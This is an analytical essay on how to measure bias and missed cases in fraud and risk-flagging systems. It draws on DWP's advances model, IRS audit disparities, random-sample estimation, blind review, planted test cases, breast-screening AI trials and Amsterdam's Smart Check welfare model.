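Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo made this argument about policing in 2020. Researchers who study racial bias in the use of force often compare people the police have stopped. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black people in the records will on average have done less to attract attention than the white people. Police could then treat Black people more harshly and still use force against both groups at similar rates. Knox and colleagues showed that the usual methods can severely understate bias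 or miss it, and that researchers cannot correct this from the records alone without strong assumptions.

The same can happen with benefit claims. Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 100 claims with serious inconsistencies and 900 with minor ones. The system flags every serious claim in both districts, but only 100 minor claims in East and 400 in West. In East, reviewers refuse 50% of the flagged serious claims and 10% of the flagged minor ones, or 60 of 200 flagged claims. Reviewers in West are harsher, refusing 70% of the serious claims and 20% of the minor ones, or 150 of 500. The overall refusal rate is 30% in both districts, so reviewers appear to treat the districts equally.

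Critics replied that researchers can often solve this problem. Johann Gaebler, William Cai and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers can measure discrimination in a later decision, such as a prosecutor's choice to charge someone after an arrest, even if the arrests were biased. They need to account for the information that influenced the later decision, so that the people they compare are alike except for their race. In the example, an analyst who compared serious cases only with serious cases and minor cases only with minor ones would see that reviewers were harsher in West.

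The critics' argument is fairly encouraging for benefits offices, where reviewers work mostly from documents and an analyst could read the same file. It is less encouraging for street policing, where officers respond to things that nobody writes down. But even where the argument holds, it lets analysts measure only the reviewers' decisions. A perfect analysis of the flagged files would not show that the system had left 800 minor cases unflagged in East and only 500 in West.

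### Retraining on what reviewers found

A biased selection can perpetuate itself if the agency trains its next model on the frauds that reviewers confirmed. Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically in 2018 for software that predicts where crime will happen. They imagined an urn with balls of two colours, each colour representing a neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

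When crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the long-run shares of patrols depend on the balls at the start and on chance early discoveries, rather than settling at an even split. When one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the police eventually send almost every patrol there.

Groups A and B show how this could work with fraud. Suppose the agency divides 1,250 checks a year in proportion to the frauds it found in each group the year before. It found 100 in A and 150 in B, so it again makes 500 checks in A and 750 in B. If the hit rate stays at 20% in both groups, it finds 100 and 150 again, and B gets more checks every year although both groups commit the same amount of fraud. If B's hit rate were 22% each year and A's stayed at 20%, B would receive about 80% of the checks after ten years.

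Some things limit the loop in real systems. As an agency works further into group B, it reaches less suspicious files, so the hit rate there should fall. Outside information, such as tip-offs, can also point to frauds in group A, though Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by the public weaken the loop without eliminating it. As a remedy, they proposed giving less weight to discoveries in places that the police visit often. That works only if the police visit each place sometimes, and an agency that never examines low-scoring claims has no discoveries from them to reweight.

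Developers can make the problem worse if they treat unexamined cases as honest. In the two-group example, the training data would label 100 frauds in A and 50 in B as honest claims. The model would learn that 1% of people in A and 1.5% in B commit fraud, when the true figure is 2% in both.

### DWP's fairness assessment

DWP's July 2025 assessment of its advances model shows how hard these problems are to avoid. It covers requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, with one request chosen at random for anyone who made several. Its first measure, "risking disparity", compares how often the model flags each group. Its second, "outcome disparity", compares how often staff refuse each group's flagged requests, which amounts to comparing hit rates.

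DWP expresses both as relative likelihoods, meaning one group's rate divided by the rate in the largest group. A value of 1 means no difference, and DWP calls values outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 "notable".

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that staff refuse a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
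| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The figure of 49 for people aged 66 and over comes from a group that made up only 0.1% of the data. People that old can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a move from tax credits, and DWP advises caution about the result. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are probably more important. The model flagged that age group 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff were much less likely to find a reason to refuse.

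DWP has withheld the number of people the model flagged, but the ratio of 49 helps set an upper limit. A group's flag rate cannot exceed 100%, so the rate for people aged 35 to 44 was at most about 2%. Given the other ratios, and because that age group is the largest, the model must have flagged fewer than 4% of requests overall. If it scored about 1.4 million requests a year, it flagged no more than about 170,000 people over three years, so the earlier upper estimate of 240,000 is probably too high. With 7,000 refusals, the hit rate would be at least 4%.

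#### How DWP read the figures

DWP calls a result "good" when the two measures are consistent, which in practice means that both are above 1 or both are below it. On this basis it was satisfied with the results for claimants under 35, couples and people who reported an illness. The model flagged claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals more often, without a matching rise in refusals. DWP said the age results suggested the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". It decided to retrain the model, hoping to reduce the age and nationality disparities, but kept it running and found "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

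Checking whether the measures move in the same direction is a weak test. Staff refused flagged requests from people reporting an illness 0.55 times as often as those from other people, and for claimants aged 55 to 65 the figure was similar, at 0.58. DWP took the first as a sign that the model worked and the second as a sign that it didn't, because the model flagged ill people less often and older people more often. Flagged couples were only about a quarter as likely to be refused as flagged single people, which under the outcome test would suggest that the model flags couples on weak evidence.

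DWP can reasonably argue that a group the model seldom flags bears less of the burden. That is a good reason to worry more about older claimants than about couples, but it does not show that the model is accurate for couples. Infra-marginality also means that their low hit rate does not prove the model is unfair to them.

Non-UK nationals are in almost the same position as group B. The model flagged them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff refused flagged requests at practically the same rate for both groups. Fraud may be about 2.2 times as common in requests made in the name of non-UK nationals. Or it may be equally common in both groups, with the model catching more than twice as much of it among non-UK nationals. The published figures fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two. Under either explanation, non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to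 be flagged and then cleared.

The group labels are also uncertain. DWP stresses that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, and it takes a claimant's age from the date of birth on the application. A refused request recorded as coming from a 60-year-old may have come from a much younger person using a stolen identity. A high refusal rate in a group is therefore poor evidence about how honest its real members are.

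#### Missing data on protected characteristics

Age was the only characteristic that DWP tested as a protected characteristic under the Equality Act. Universal Credit applicants can choose whether to answer questions about matters such as ethnicity and religion. DWP uses the answers only if the response rate is at least 70%, and the rate among people the model flagged was lower. The department could calculate age because everyone has to give a date of birth.

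The 70% rule is sensible, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But it prevents DWP from checking how the people most affected by the model are treated. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

DWP also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the Equality Act, which defines race to include nationality. A disparity of 2.27 by race would normally need a stronger justification than one in an unprotected characteristic.

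The 2025 disparities had already appeared in an internal analysis from February 2024, which found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. At the time, the department had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, later looked into the model and took no further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP shared classified information showing that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens with protected rights were not at increased risk of disadvantage.

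That conclusion goes further than the published evidence. A model can single out a group without using the characteristic itself, as DUO's student-grant profile did, and the 2.27 figure shows that this model flags non-UK nationals more often. The figure covers all non-UK nationals, so the rate for EU citizens could be lower, but DWP has not published it separately.

#### What retraining could change

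Retraining is likely to help older claimants more than non-UK nationals. The records contain many requests from older people that the model flagged and staff approved, and a new model can learn from those false alarms. The hit rate for non-UK nationals is already about the same as for UK nationals, so training on the flagged cases is unlikely to lower non-UK nationals' scores much. If the model misses more fraud among UK nationals, the evidence is in requests it did not flag.

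DWP has some of that evidence in its control cases, which include a random sample of low-risk requests. It is unclear whether the model is trained on them. The assessment reports no separate results for these cases by age or nationality, though these would help show which explanation of the 2.27 is right.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues had much better data and could answer some of the questions DWP left open. They studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They also had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014, which the IRS carries out to measure how much tax people underreport. An early version of the study appeared in January 2023.

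The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. If *b* is a taxpayer's probability of being Black and *Y* is 1 for an audited return and 0 otherwise, the first estimate is

gap = Σ*bY* ÷ Σ*b* − Σ(1 − *b*)*Y* ÷ Σ(1 − *b*).

This formula counts someone with a 60% probability of being Black as 60% Black and 40% non-Black. If the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same probability, the formula underestimates the gap, because it counts some of the Black taxpayers' audits towards the non-Black group.

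The second estimate fits a straight line to the audit rate against *b* and takes the difference between the audit rates at the line's two ends. It overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names or neighbourhoods are audited more for another reason, such as lower income. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both estimates erred in the expected direction. The true gap should therefore lie between them.

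The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Because the IRS audits only about 0.5% of returns, this means it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The researchers found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018.

#### Why race-blind selection produced a gap

Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits its claimants more often than most taxpayers. But even among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. Software selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns with no manual review of the selection. The software did not use race, so deliberate unequal treatment is an unlikely explanation.

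Elzayn and colleagues could test other explanations because the random audits showed who had underreported tax, including people the IRS would not normally have audited. They simulated several ways of choosing the same number of EITC returns. Some ranked returns by the errors the random audits had found, which no real agency could know in advance, and others ranked them by a model's predictions.

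| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of tax credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap depended heavily on what the model was built to find. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules, and these errors were more common on Black taxpayers' returns, perhaps partly because the rules fit some families badly. The largest amounts of underreported tax came mainly from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. A model built to find all underreported tax would have reversed the gap.

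This would not have shown up in the hit rates. About 89% of the returns that one model chose for predicted credit overclaims contained some underreporting, compared with 90% of those the other chose for predicted underreporting of any kind. But the first model selected Black claimants more than twice as often as others, while the second selected them about a quarter as often and found nearly twice as much unpaid tax per return.

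The choice of target does not explain the whole gap. The actual gap among EITC claimants was about 2 percentage points, but ranking returns by their true credit overclaims would have produced a gap of only 1.1 points. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For instance, the IRS uses information about the father in birth records to help check whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and this information was more likely to be missing for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

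One practical reason for the IRS to prefer credit overclaims is that they are cheap to check. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need more skilled auditors or have to audit fewer people.

#### What the IRS has done since

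The IRS accepted the main finding fairly quickly. In May 2023 Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote that initial internal work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would predict (Tax Notes, *Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates*). He also warned that any estimate by race was very uncertain. By September the IRS (2023) had told Congress that its own work validated the study's general findings. It had made a first round of changes to how it selected EITC cases, which tests suggested would reduce the disparities and increase the return on each audit. It also planned to focus more on tax evasion by wealthy people.

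The IRS does not seem to have published a later figure for the racial gap, so it is unclear how well the changes worked. The agency has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 financial year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Having fewer skilled auditors would make it harder for the IRS to move from cheap audits by mail to audits of business income. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits focus overwhelmingly on people at the two ends of the income scale.

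## Measuring a flagging system with random samples, blind review and test cases

An agency can estimate what its flagging system misses by checking a random sample of the cases the system did not flag. Elzayn and colleagues could explain much of the racial gap in US tax audits only because the IRS also audits some returns at random. An agency can also test its reviewers by hiding the flag to see how much they depend on it, or by mixing in cases with known answers to see how often they get one wrong.

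### Checking unflagged cases

The agency lists every claim the system did not flag in a given period, draws some at random, and has reviewers examine them as thoroughly as flagged ones. In the example of 100,000 claims, suppose the office checks 2,000 of the 96,430 unflagged claims and finds 8 frauds, or 0.4% of the sample. It would then estimate that the system missed about 390 frauds in total. Because the sample contained only 8 frauds, this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 170 to 760.

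Reviewers also confirmed 600 frauds among the flagged claims, so the system seems to catch about 61% of all fraud, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 78%. This range is wide, but the records of flagged cases alone could not rule out a system that catches only 6%. If the system caught that little, the sample would have contained about 195 frauds.

Greater precision is expensive. To halve the width of the interval, the office has to check about four times as many claims. With 8,000 checks it would expect to find 33 frauds, which gives an interval of about 270 to 560. Finding nothing is also less reassuring than it sounds. If 2,000 checks turned up no fraud at all, the system could still have missed about 145 cases. (A handy rule is that the upper limit is three divided by the sample size.)

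Random samples provide little information about small groups. If 5% of claimants belong to one nationality, about 100 of the 2,000 sampled claims will come from that group, and the office would expect to find less than one case of fraud among them. An agency has to draw extra cases from the smaller groups to learn whether the system misses more fraud in one group than another, which DWP's published figures don't show.

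Mistakes by the people doing the checks can greatly distort the estimate, because each sampled claim stands for 48 others. If they wrongly find fraud in 0.5% of the honest claims they review, they will record about 10 frauds that do not exist, and the estimate will rise from 390 to about 870. The office should have a second person confirm every fraud found in the sample. Checks also miss fraud that leaves no trace in the documents, so the result estimates only detectable fraud.

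### The estimator

Agencies often want to examine some kinds of case more heavily than others. They can still estimate the total fairly if they know each case's chance of selection. The standard method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952:

estimated total = Σ *yᵢ* ÷ *πᵢ*,

where the sum covers every case the agency examined, *yᵢ* is 1 if case *i* is fraudulent and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the agency would examine that case. In words, each fraud counts as one divided by its chance of being examined.

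The office examines every flagged claim, so *πᵢ* is 1 and each of the 600 frauds counts once. An unflagged claim has a 2,000 in 96,430 chance of being sampled, so each of the 8 frauds in the sample counts 48.2 times. The estimated total number of frauds is 600 + 386 = 986, close to the true 1,000.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the office repeated the draw many times. A fraud with a 2% chance of selection appears in one draw out of 50 on average and counts as 50 when it does, so its average contribution is one. This works only if every claim has some chance of selection.

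### Dividing the audit budget

Suppose the office can afford 2,000 careful audit checks and wants to divide them between flagged claims, where reviewers may have made mistakes, and unflagged ones. A rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives each group a share of the checks in proportion to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the number of claims in the group and *p* is the share that are fraudulent. If a check costs more in one group, the office divides that group's figure by the square root of the cost. The rule favours large groups and groups where the answer is uncertain. Here it assigns about 350 checks to the flagged claims and 1,650 to the unflagged ones. Flagged claims are under 4% of the total but get 18% of the checks, because their outcomes are much harder to predict.

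The office does not know *p* in advance, so it has to start with a guess or a small pilot. The rule is also designed only to give the best estimate of total fraud. An office mainly worried about wrongful refusals should audit more of the flagged claims.

Dividing the unflagged claims by score also helps. Suppose 10,000 of them scored just below the threshold and contain 250 of the 400 missed frauds. If the office spends all 2,000 checks on unflagged claims, the rule assigns about 600 to this band and 1,400 to the remaining 86,430 claims. This split gives the same precision as about 2,900 checks drawn at random from all the unflagged claims.

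Many agencies check only the flagged cases, which can be badly misleading. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, examined 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The model seldom applied the remote label wrongly, so a check of the flagged postings would have found few errors. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. A pay study using these labels would have understated the gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

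Farahat recommends drawing records from both groups and concentrating on where misses are most likely. That advice should apply to fraud, where the cases a model misses may also differ from those it catches. If the missed frauds are typically larger, a count alone will understate the money lost, so auditors should also record amounts.

### Audits that pursue likely cases

Most people checked in a random sample have done nothing wrong. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked whether the IRS could use the same audits to collect unpaid tax and to measure how much goes unpaid. The agency normally does these jobs separately. It audits about 15,000 returns a year at random, almost line by line, and chooses most of its other audits because it expects to find unpaid tax.

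Their method, adaptive bin sampling, uses a model to predict how much tax each return underreports, then groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It draws a bin at random, with higher-risk bins more likely to be drawn, and picks a return at random from it. Every return has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator still works. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours high-risk bins.

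Henderson and colleagues tested this on returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had already audited at random, so they knew the right answers. Each year, a method selected 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the audit results a year later. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data. In the table, bias is how far, on average, the estimate of mean underreporting was from the true value, and spread is how much the estimate varied between subsets.

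| How the method chose returns | Underreported tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive bins, set to find more tax | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for steadier estimates | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Mostly highest predictions, with a small random sample for the estimate | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
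| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing only the cases with the highest predictions found the most tax but gave a consistently wrong estimate. Adaptive bins found nearly as much tax and removed almost all the bias, but their estimate varied much more. With a spread of 31%, a single result could easily be wrong by a third. The spread is partly due to the small number of audits (600), and a larger programme would reduce it.

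The small random sample did surprisingly well, finding about as much tax as adaptive bins. Its estimate is also unbiased in theory, so the 4.3% in the table probably reflects the sample's small size. An agency without specialist statisticians could reasonably start with this method and move to a more complex one later.

In a follow-up the same year, Ben Chugg, Henderson and colleagues used entropy regularisation, which rewards the selection method for spreading its choices more widely. Their estimates were nearly unbiased, and the method better balanced the amount of tax found against the steadiness of the estimate. Henderson and colleagues reported that the IRS was incorporating this line of research into its selection methods. However, their test used past audits, and taxpayers might behave differently if they knew how the agency chose whom to audit.

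### Hiding the flag from reviewers

In a blind review, reviewers do not know whether or why the system flagged a case. The agency mixes flagged cases with randomly chosen control cases, removes any sign of the score, and compares the verdicts for the two groups. If reviewers refuse 25% of the flagged claims and 2% of the control claims, the model is picking out claims that reviewers are more likely to refuse even when they cannot see the flag.

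Measuring deference requires another comparison, in which the agency takes only flagged claims and decides at random which reviewers learn about the flag. The two sets of files are alike on average, so any difference in refusals comes from knowing about the flag. DWP hides the flag from all its reviewers, so its control group can help measure the model's accuracy but not how reviewers would respond to seeing the flag.

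This comparison needs a lot of cases. In the earlier example, reviewers refused 897 of the 3,570 flagged claims, or 25.1%. If knowing about the flag increased wrongful refusals by 26%, the figure from the research on clinical software, they would refuse 27.3%. The office would need about 6,500 claims in each half of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, far more than one queue contains. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that reviewers judge claims independently of the flag.

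A difference in refusals also does not show which decisions were right. The additional claimants refused could be honest people who were wrongly suspected because of the flag, or frauds whom reviewers would otherwise have missed. To find out, experienced staff who have not seen the flag would need to review the disputed files. Even if they agree with the model, they may share its mistakes, since it probably learned from their colleagues' past decisions.

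Blinding is easy to spoil. If the office requests three months of bank statements only after a flag, reviewers will soon realize that a file containing them was flagged. A separate queue, an unusual delay or a note asking about one particular account would also reveal the flag. The agency would have to request the same documents for the control cases, which places a real burden on people chosen at random, or leave the documents out of every file.

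Hiding too much can remove evidence the reviewer needs. Farahat wanted people to judge whether a job was remote without seeing the salary, because seeing it seemed to influence readers' answers, though the evidence for that was only suggestive. But removing every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the evidence about remote work in 6–12% of postings. A benefits office that blacked out everything that had affected the model's output could likewise leave the reviewer unable to judge the claim.

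Agencies can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which files the system flagged. Reviewers should do somewhat better than chance even if the blinding works, because flagged files look more suspicious on average. If they are almost always right, or mention the bank statements when asked how they knew, the blinding has failed.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Because all the opinions were on record before anyone compared them, the researchers could tell what the AI had added.

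### Planting cases with known answers

Airports test their screeners by projecting an image of a gun or a bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software shows that the image was a test. The airport knows how many fake threats it added, so it can calculate how many each screener missed, which it couldn't do from real bags alone.

An agency could write fictional claims and slip them into its reviewers' queue. If it planted 100 fraudulent claims and reviewers missed 15, their miss rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 24%. It would also have to plant honest claims, because otherwise a reviewer who refused every claim would get a perfect score. A planted claim that starts at the application form tests the whole process, including the model, while one placed directly in the queue tests only the reviewer.

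An agency cannot use planted cases to measure how much fraud exists, because it decides how many to plant. The cases also cover only the kinds of fraud that their designers thought of. Reviewers may spot them if the fictional claimants have little history or never answer the phone. Planting many frauds would also make reviewers see fraud more often, which would change how they judge cases. Planting a few cases regularly is probably best.

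An agency can test for discrimination by planting pairs of claims that are identical except for one characteristic, such as nationality, and checking whether they receive the same treatment. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) used this design in a simulation where AI agents allocated hospital beds and other AI agents audited the decisions. In 70 of 1,152 pairs, the two patients got different outcomes although their medical needs were identical. No agent in the chain flagged 21 of those 70.

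Because the simulation recorded every unequal outcome, Arslan could find out why so many went unnoticed. When the auditors had too much work, they examined only 66% of the unequal cases, but they recognised the bias in those cases about as often as when they had less. This was a small study of a single AI model, so it provides little evidence about human auditors. Still, it suggests that an agency should record the cases its auditors never opened separately from the errors they missed in cases they opened.

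Testing the model without involving people takes less effort: change a detail in a real record and calculate the score again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tried this on two public datasets, replacing characteristics such as sex, race and an age indicator with those of the more favoured group. In the income dataset, reviewing the 5% of decisions that ranked highest on this test would uncover 55% of the people whose outcome these characteristics had worsened, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership.

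The test measures how the model uses a characteristic, not whether its flags are right. It would also miss indirect effects like the one in DWP's model, which flags non-UK nationals more often although nationality is reportedly not one of its risk factors.

### Having two people read the same case

Duplicate review shows how much a verdict depends on who reads the file. Two reviewers examine the same claim without conferring, and the agency compares their answers. The raw rate of agreement can overstate their consistency, because two reviewers who each refuse 10% of claims at random will still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If two reviewers with the same 10% refusal rate agreed on 91% of claims, their kappa would be only 0.5.

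Two reviews of the same batch can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 frauds, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's frauds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the frauds in the batch, those 50 imply a total of 75. Together the reviewers found 70, so both missed about 5. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

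The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss different frauds. If both overlook the same difficult ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Staff who share an office and a training course probably miss some of the same frauds.

Screening programmes show the value and limits of a second reader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in Germany two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a joint discussion or an arbitrator may settle the result. Even so, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. European guidelines recommend two readers, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists.

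### A randomised trial of AI triage

That shortage led to the most convincing test of AI triage so far. MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

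*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. These are the closest measure screening has of missed cases, though some will have developed after the mammogram. The table also includes the detection rate from an earlier analysis of the trial, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

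| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as fewer missed cancers, which the trial does not quite establish. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. The evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers is stronger.

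MASAI measured the combined results of the software and radiologists, which a health service needs to know before it adopts the method. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks on the images. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

The results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. In Norwegian data, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. A cut-off of 10 therefore no longer selects quite the same women, even though the change looks like an improvement. An agency that retrains its fraud model every year would likewise need to repeat at least part of its testing.

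A benefits office could copy the design by randomly assigning claims to its existing process or to one with a model, but it would lack two of the trial's advantages. Missed cancers usually come to light within a few years, while successful frauds may never be discovered, so the office would have to look for them with random checks in both groups. Also, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram in MASAI, whereas in many flagging systems nobody reads the low-scoring cases.

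Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, randomised what happened after the flag. It took women whom radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to an extra MRI scan or no scan, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, Hall (2026) reports that women who had the scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. This design tests whether acting on a flag helps. A tax office could use it to learn whether sending flagged taxpayers a warning letter changes what they declare.

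England began a much larger screening trial in November 2026. It is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model called Smart Check more carefully than most public bodies do, and then abandoned it. The model scored new applications for social assistance using 15 pieces of information, including assets, previous benefits and housing situation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the city's enforcement staff, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications that had real problems.

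The city first ran the model on past applications, from April 2021 to March 2022, and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged. This had no consequences for the applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model. The reinvestigations showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to flag someone wrongly if the person had a non-Western nationality. The city also examined its caseworkers' choices, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to flag women and Dutch nationals wrongly.

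The model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure of fairness and against Dutch applicants by another. The city measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The city's choice is easy to defend, because its measure counts the people who are investigated needlessly.

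The developers then adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. In 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The new version flagged more people than the old process had, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The alderman responsible stopped the project that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

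In its summary of the pilot on openresearch.amsterdam, the city wrote that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports, however, found that the model was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Both could be right about bias. Suppose the 1,600 applicants included equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, which could easily happen by chance. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a less likely explanation. A pilot this size could reveal a possible problem but not reliably measure it, and the city was reasonable to stop when it could not rule out discrimination.

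The sources also disagree about whether there was a comparison group. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry fits the second account better. It describes enforcement staff checking the applications the model had flagged, and other staff handling the rest, which they could refer. Those staff were responding to the model's choices rather than selecting applications independently.

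If the city had randomly sent half the applications through the old process, it could have compared the two methods on the same kinds of applicants in the same months. It would also have learned whether the new bias came from the model or from a change in who was applying. Instead, it went back to the caseworkers' process, which its own analysis had found was biased.

### Objections to random checks

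People may object that random checks burden the innocent. In the sample of 2,000 unflagged claims, 1,992 people have done nothing wrong, and nothing about their claims looked suspicious. Research cited by Henderson and colleagues suggests that an unnecessary investigation can also seem unfair and may make people less willing to comply later.

An agency can limit the burden of checks by paying the claim first and checking afterwards, using documents it already has, and contacting people only when it finds a discrepancy. Amsterdam's repeat investigations show that a test need not affect anyone's benefit. The burden is also relatively small in a large system, because precision depends mainly on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of claims, so the agencies that flag the most people have the weakest excuse for not sampling. For DWP, which pays 1.4 million advances a year, 2,000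 checks would affect about one request in 700.

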